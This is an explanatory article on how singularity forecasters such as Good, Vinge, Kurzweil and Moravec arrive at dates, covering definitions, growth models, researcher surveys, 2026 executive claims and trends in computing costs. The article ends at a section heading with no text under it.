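# Singularity predictions: how believers arrive at a date, and why their dates differ

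## What a singularity is, and the dates that have been given for it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, though some also list brain implants and biological enhancement as possible causes. Since the 1960s several of them have given a year, or a narrow range of years, for the singularity or for the AI milestone they expect to lead to it, a practice known as date-setting. The best-known dates fall between 2000 and 2045. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast host that the singularity was already under way, as Fortune (2026) reported.

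The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, explains it with the function y = 1/x: as x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit, and at zero y is undefined. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where density is in theory infinite. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history, saying that accelerating technology seemed to be leading to a singularity after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later gave the idea the forms now in use.

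### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good, a British statistician, argued from what machines might be able to do rather than from the pace of technology. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any person could. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

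Good also answered an economic objection. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not pay for itself, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. On that view, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in nearly every field, would cost only twice as much as human-level AI, which matches people across intellectual tasks and is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

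Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, was more interested in how such a runaway would affect prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would outpace people roughly as people have outpaced animals.

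Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their careful extrapolations now reached something unknowable after a few decades instead of millions of years. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". His singularity required superhuman intelligence, which could come from machines that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, which would give people only more technical riches than they could absorb.

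Kurzweil, an inventor, describes the singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that human life is never the same again. People merge with their machines, and he considers the resulting civilisation human, although most of its thinking is no longer biological. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects people to begin connecting the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and to have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people's minds will grow with the technology quickly enough for them to adapt, although present-day minds cannot grasp the change. He wrote in 2005 that he had found it difficult but not impossible to see past the singularity in advance.

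### Three schools, and what each implies about dates

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for all of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports, sorted the discussion into three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, but that technology feeds on itself and speeds up. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Setting a date requires the strong claim, because the core claim gives reason to think that intuitive guesses are too late but doesn't show by how many years.

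Yudkowsky named Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, so if technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be much stranger than a world with better gadgets. Its strong claim is that predicting a superhuman intelligence takes at least as much intelligence as it has, so everything after such a mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable. In Yudkowsky's example, a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to know where it would move.

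The arrival itself, however, comes before the horizon, so even the strong claim allows a date for it, though it doesn't provide one. When Vinge gave a date, he relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is the kind of reasoning that defines accelerating change.

The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. It holds that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers use their extra ability to make themselves smarter still. The strong version adds a condition borrowed from nuclear physics, which is that the loop runs away if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... adds up to ten improvements, and the process dies out.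 If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round after the first produces about 117 improvements by itself, and the growth continues until it meets a physical limit.

Yudkowsky claimed that the ascent would be fast, though not necessarily smooth, because progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. He was describing what happens after the figure passes one, so a forecaster needs a different argument to find the year in which it does.

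His main point was that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. A person can consistently believe that technology is speeding up, that it will one day produce minds better than human ones, and that those minds will both improve themselves and make the world very strange. One example of a conflict is a forecast for 2099 that assumes Moore's law, the long-running trend toward smaller transistors and more powerful chips, will continue unchanged after smarter-than-human AI arrives. It contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim that progress after that arrival would be much faster than the old trend. These two strong claims also fit poorly together, since anyone who expects a rapid climb to superintelligence is already predicting something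 about what lies beyond the horizon.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". But the founders also mixed ideas from different schools. Vinge based his date on hardware trends, and Kurzweil's principles included a cycle in which machines improve their own design faster and faster. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, still uses the three-way division in its entry on the singularity.

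### Three kinds of growth

Many dates come from a growth curve and depend heavily on its shape. Exponential growth means growing by a constant percentage per period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 4 after twenty years and 1,024 after a hundred. It never becomes infinite, and no year differs in kind from any other, so a forecaster has to choose a level that counts as the singularity and then find the year in which the curve reaches it.

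In Kurzweil's version of accelerating change, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, the rate of exponential growth itself grows. He calls this "double" exponential growth. It is faster than ordinary exponential growth but still finite at every date, and he has written that he means "singularity" as a metaphor.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. Suppose the same quantity again starts at 1 and takes ten years to double, but the second doubling takes five years, the third two and a half, and so on. These times (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) add up to 20, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into twenty years. The formula is y = 20/(20 − t), where t is the time in years. The quantity grows by 5% a year when y is 1, by 10% a year when y is 2, and reaches infinity at t = 20. This is the 1/x curve again, and here the equation gives a date without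 anyone choosing a level. No physical quantity can follow the formula all the way to infinity, so the formula must stop describing the world by that date.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If a quantity on such a curve starts at 1, at first doubles about every ten years, and has a ceiling of 100, it reaches 3.9 after twenty years. A pure exponential would reach 4, so early measurements alone would hardly separate the two. After a hundred years, the logistic curve has reached 91 and the exponential has reached 1,024.

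Growth on this curve is fastest at half the ceiling, after about 66 years. The Extropians, an early group of technology enthusiasts, once defined the singularity as a similar point, when technology develops fastest before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky set this definition aside because no argument came with it. Vinge described a possible levelling-off in which hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

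### The dates

Predictors have dated different things. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to carry out about 100 trillion instructions per second to match the brain, and forecast that home computers would reach that speed before 2030. Kurzweil has given dates for the singularity itself and for an earlier event, a machine passing the Turing test. A machine passes if people cannot tell its side of a text conversation from a human being's.

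Some recent forecasts concern milestones only a year or two away. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) forecast when AI systems would reach new insights and when robots would work in the physical world. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports another Altman forecast, of when AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

| Who | Year made | Event dated | Year given | Years ahead |
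|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | up to 35 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Home computers with the brain's processing power | before 2030 | under 32 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 30 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity, as a merger of human and machine intelligence | 2045 | 40 |
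| Altman | 2025 | AI systems that reach new insights | 2026 | 1 |
| Altman | 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 | 2 |
| Altman, in Shivam | 2026 | AI does a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | about 2 |
| Altman, in Fortune | 2026 | The singularity | 2026 | 0 |

The predictors differed in how confident they were about these years. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century. Vinge first wrote "within thirty years", then added calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. His range runs from the earliest to the latest date that would not surprise him, and he put no probability on it. Moravec assumed that chip makers would keep up their pace for three more decades. Altman called the 2026 milestone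 likely but wrote only that 2027 "may" bring the robots. Kurzweil has been the steadiest. In 2024 he repeated both of his years, by then 5 and 21 years off, and wrote that the singularity was still on schedule.

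## How the choice of event changes the date

Two people can agree on how fast AI will improve and still name years decades apart, because they are predicting different events. Seven events come up regularly: a machine passing the Turing test, human-level AI, the automation of AI research, superintelligence, runaway self-improvement, explosive economic growth, and the merger of people with machines. Each can happen without the next, though forecasters often treat them as stages of one process.

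A program can hold a convincing conversation without being able to do most jobs. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that researchers have said for years that AI systems reliably pass the Turing test, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". AI could take over AI research while people were still better at nursing or plumbing. Automated research might then not lead to runaway progress, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Even rapid improvements inside a few laboratories might take years to change the economy. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies would still have to redesign their work, and workers would have to decide when to trust the new systems.

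Experts who agree about one of these events often disagree about the next. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI might recursively improve itself but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more doubtful that growth would become explosive. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a larger survey that included economists, AI company employees and skilled forecasters. Most of the experts expected significant progress in AI but no economic transformation in the near term.

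Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers which of several milestones AI had already reached. About 22% said that AGI existed, 26% said that AI could already help build better versions of itself with little human involvement, and only 6% said that superintelligence existed. The sample is small, but the researchers were all looking at the same AI systems in the same month.

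### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of how much the choice of event matters. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

One group of 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

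Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves in each group. The average reached 10% in 2027 for the group asked about every task and in 2037 for the group asked about every occupation, a gap of ten years. The 50% dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years.

A gap of this size is hard to defend. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Yet a large gap has appeared in every wave of the survey.

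| Year of survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* contains the newest results from the survey, which is run by the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the people it invited replied. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its sample.

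Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap. One of the explanations they offered is that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for occupations. But the disruption would have to be extremely long to account for a 69-year gap.

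The examples that people saw may have mattered more. Before respondents estimated when every occupation would be automated, they had to do the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The survey's examples of tasks were easier, and respondents expected AI to have at least an even chance of managing 33 of the 39 within ten years. Anyone who took the examples as typical would expect "every task" to come sooner than "every occupation".

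In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggested that people might think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Among the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last, the largest group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences, with 77. These answers are evidence against this being the main explanation.

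The preprint also suggests that respondents may have dated the replacement of workers, although the question excluded this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, makes the same mistake. It describes the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's definition. The choice of examples and the confusion with adoption seem the better explanations, and both could have contributed. Asking the same people both questions, in varying order, would help separate the two explanations.

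The date also depended on how the question was asked, even when the event was the same. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. A headline such as "Researchers expect AGI in 2047" therefore relies on an average of two quite different answers and leaves out the much later answer about occupations.

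The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people in every profession (superintelligence) would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Someone who accepted those figures and was certain that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2047 would put the chance of superintelligence at 10% by 2049 and 60% by 2077.

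One of the survey's tasks has already shown that these events can happen far apart. In 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. AI reached that milestone about two decades before the survey's even-chance date, but it did not become better than people at every other task at the same time.

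### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In 2026, technology executives began to describe the singularity as already happening, but they used the word for several of these events. Elon Musk, head of the AI developer xAI, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had effectively arrived. Huang meant human-level AI, not anything that follows from it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

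Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis described the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal, so he was placing the singularity itself in the near future. Musk returned to the subject in July. Axios quotes his reason as "AI is already superhuman at many things", a much lower standard than Good set for an ultraintelligent machine.

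Altman made his remark on 25 July and did not define "singularity". A month earlier, he had forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). The two statements are consistent only if the singularity begins before AI surpasses people. Vinge, by contrast, expected superhuman intelligence to cause the singularity.

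Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, helps to explain what he meant. He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. But his evidence was that AI tools were helping scientists to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. For Altman, the singularity is a gradual process that starts when AI becomes useful to AI researchers, and AI can meet that undemanding condition many years before an intelligence explosion.

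Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to Altman's March 2028 forecast for AI's share of OpenAI's research, and took it to mean that Altman did not really believe the threshold had passed. This objection is strong if the threshold is AI improving itself without people. It is weaker against the gradual process in Altman's essay, which requires only a "larval" version of self-improvement.

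In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. People have not merged with machines, he wrote, and they can still look ahead and switch AI off. To test for a stage beyond AGI, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two of them. He was writing before OpenAI's October mathematics papers, so the count may be out of date, but his argument holds as long as AI still can't do some of the tasks. His point about control is weaker, because he says himself that greed stops companies from switching AI off, and that could leave AI as hard to control as if switching it off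 were impossible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. A person who crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing special when crossing, so people inside the singularity might be unable to date its start. Bostrom still named a sign that observers could look for, recursive self-improvement. He saw only its "first stirrings", because AI systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work after training. He compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes the same objection.

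Seth argued against trusting the feeling that a turning point has come, because from any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. People in 1990 or 2010 could have had the same impression of computing. The impression comes from constant percentage growth and doesn't show where on the curve the observer is.

### Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions in late 2026

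Good's definition involves a machine and a process. The machine must far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and by late 2026 no known system did. AI came closest in mathematics and remained uneven in other kinds of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its models still had large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

The evidence is stronger for the process, the loop in which machines design better machines. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In November 2026 they reported that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI was the main reason. Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly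 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

A doubled pace of research is not yet an explosion. If AI help makes research twice as fast and the pace then stays the same, ten years of progress takes five, but the pace does not keep rising. A single doubling therefore does not show whether the loop has met Yudkowsky's condition for a runaway. According to Axios, people at AI companies were still choosing the research goals and validating the results in August. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the more alarmed forecasters, wrote in November that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. By Good's definition, part of the loop was running in late 2026, but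 the explosion had not started.

Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human intelligence and a future that people can no longer foresee. The October papers are again the best evidence that it has been met. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to understand the proofs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that month that the singularity had begun. In his newsletter, he defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

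Clark cited Vinge, but Clark's definition is closer to the idea Vinge attributed to von Neumann, in which ordinary progress produces more than people can absorb. A backlog of proofs that nobody has had time to understand fits that description, but it doesn't show that people's models of the future have stopped working. Mathematicians may have reached something like Vinge's horizon in their own field, since few of them could have said in 2025 which problems would still be open a year later. The evidence is thinner outside mathematics.

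The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, although they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, and the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. But Stripe can still measure these changes against the previous year. They suggest that AI is making it easier to start a business, a change Vinge could easily have imagined.

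Kurzweil defines the singularity as a merger of people and machines and expects it by 2045, so its absence in 2026 does not yet count for or against him. It is less clear what he would accept as a merger. In remarks published in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that people had already put language and purpose into machines, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are". The merger has already begun if using such a machine counts, but it is still a long way off if people have to connect their brains to computers.

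### What a checkable definition needs

Forecasters can settle when an event happened only if its definition specifies something observable and how much of it is enough. They also need to agree on a deadline and on who will judge the result. "Better than people at every task" is clear but hard to test, because nobody can try every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* instead uses percentages and a cost limit, and its expert panel decides by majority vote whether AGI exists.

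Kurzweil accepted much more detailed terms in a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. In 2002 Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

The two men published the rules along with the bet. Each of three judges holds a two-hour typed conversation with a computer and with each of three people, without knowing which is which. The interviews take 24 hours in total. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the human candidates. A committee of Kapor, Kurzweil and a third member, or people they appoint, oversees the test.

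These conditions are much harder to meet than those of many everyday versions of the Turing test. A chatbot that fooled one person for five minutes would not meet them, so reports that AI has passed "the Turing test" settle the bet only if the test followed the same rules. The ranking requirement also guards against judges who call every candidate human, because the computer must still seem about as human as the real people.

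Kapor and Kurzweil required the people in the test to be biological humans, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence had not been enhanced by machines. Without that rule, the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil expects could one day present the judges with a candidate who was both.

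## Dates worked out from the growth of computing power

The 2029 deadline in Kurzweil's bet and Moravec's forecast for home computers come from the same kind of calculation. The forecaster estimates how many calculations per second the human brain performs, measures how fast the price of computing is falling, and finds the year in which a set sum, usually $1,000, will buy a machine as fast as a brain. The forecaster then assumes that intelligence will follow, either at once or after a few more years of work on software. Kurzweil was still reasoning this way in 2024, when the NZ Herald reported that he pointed to a chart of the computing power a dollar could buy and said its rising line showed why the singularity was only 20 years away.

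### How Moravec and Kurzweil reached their dates

Moravec built vision systems for robots, so he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement much as his programs did. He estimated that the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

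Moravec supported this figure with Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec thought, Kasparov would have needed only a three-hundredth of it, and that would have been just as hard to rule out.

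By this estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 already had at least a hundredth of the brain's computing power. Moravec discounted them because he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Moravec noted in *Rise of the Robots* that a new $1,600 laptop could then run a little over 500 million instructions per second. Reaching 100 trillion takes about 18 doublings. By his account, computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1999, 18 doublings would end in about 2035 at the postwar pace, 2026 at the 1980s pace and 2017 at the latest pace. His date of "before 2030" left room for progress to slow down.

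Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold by then. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes the revisions. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and arrived at a trillion per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion. He later scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. His predicted date barely changed, because the price of computing had also fallen faster than he expected.

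In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a machine that does what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

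| Who | Year made | Brain's calculations per second | Price of the hardware | Year it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1974 | 10¹² | a few billion dollars | about 1984, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Moravec | mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | before 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 |

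Kurzweil accepted that a fast enough computer would not be intelligent without the right software, which he expected to get by copying the brain's methods. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, that researchers would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that the hardware and software for human-level AI would both exist by the end of that decade. Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* quotes him as expecting the brain to be completely reverse engineered by 2029. His date therefore allowed several years for the software to catch up with the hardware.

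AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of Kurzweil's argument, from 2029 to 2045. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new computers will perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined, and Kurzweil sets the singularity at that point.

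Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on a threshold he chose himself, machine intelligence a billion times greater than that of all humanity. He wrote that the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity, but AI Impacts found it unclear why machines that matched all of humanity would not already be disruptive. If computing power doubles every year, lowering the threshold to a million moves the date from 2045 to 2035.

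In an October 2024 interview transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis similarly asked Kurzweil why the singularity would take until 2045 if AI could do everything people can do by 2029. Kurzweil answered that by the singularity he means a merger that would expand human intelligence a millionfold, whereas more intelligence of the human kind would only amplify people. He also rejected a sudden takeoff. He did not explain why the expansion would be a millionfold.

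### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects computing to keep getting cheaper because each generation of technology helps people build the next. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, illustrates the argument with pottery furnaces, which led to smelting and eventually to bronze and steel tools. In the same way, engineers use computers to design better computers.

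Kurzweil's mathematical model begins with two quantities: V, the computing power that a dollar buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth.

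He then adds spending on computing, N, and assumes it also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to both spending and computing power, the equation becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The percentage growth rate now rises exponentially, which makes W a double exponential. A somewhat stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W², would make W grow hyperbolically and reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil rejects that version because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks a double exponential matches the data.

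The model leaves out the possibility that improvements may become harder to find. It also produces double-exponential growth only while spending grows exponentially. If spending levelled off, the growth rate would stop rising.

Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines and computers. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines belonged to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, but a new one takes over as the old one reaches its limits, so the trend continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

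Béla Nagy and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011). They analysed long records of how well machines store, transmit and process information, and found growth faster than exponential. Kurzweil was therefore right that the growth rate of computing power rose over the twentieth century, but his dates also require it to have kept rising afterwards.

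### What computing power has cost since 2005

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix gives a testable formula, fitted to the twentieth-century data, for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys: 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The doubling time is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2005 and 11 months in 2023. By this formula, computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

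In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is only a twentieth of the increase the formula gives. It means computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2001. In 2001 he also stressed that his chart curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, but in 2024 he described the line as "roughly straight".

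The longer record fits the later description. In a March 2025 talk, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that the computing power a dollar buys had grown 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months. His own figures support a long exponential trend, but they no longer show the growth rate increasing, as it must under his law.

Other measurements show slower progress. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which covers data up to 2017, found that the price of a fixed amount of computing had been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. The amount of computing a dollar buys had therefore gone from doubling about every 14 months to doubling every three to five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found doubling times of 2.1 years for graphics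 processors (GPUs) designed for machine learning and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

These sources measured different things. Kurzweil plots the best value for money he can find at each date, AI Impacts looked at the cheapest price for one kind of arithmetic, and Epoch AI compared GPUs with one another. The choice of measure affects how fast computing appears to get cheaper more than whether it does, and the predicted date depends on that rate.

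*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong post, defends Kurzweil against the slower estimates. It adds a recent graphics card to his chart and concludes that the trend continued essentially without slowing from 1900 to 2023. But a chart on that scale is a poor test of a slowdown. Over 18 years, doubling every 16 months instead of every 25 gives a result about 30 times larger, a difference that is easy to miss on a chart spanning about 20 orders of magnitude.

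Whether hardware matched the brain on time depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. David Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's book in *The Spectator*, put what a dollar buys at about 12 million calculations per second in 2005 and 48 billion now. Applying Kurzweil's 11,200-fold increase to the same starting point gives a current figure of about 134 billion. By these numbers, $1,000 buys between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

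If one treats Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations as equivalent, Moravec's forecast has therefore come true, or nearly so, several years before his deadline. Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing power a given price would buy, 10¹⁶ by 2023, was too high by a factor of roughly 100. But he has since lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴, and by that figure the hardware arrived about on schedule.

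### Moore's law and the people who kept it going

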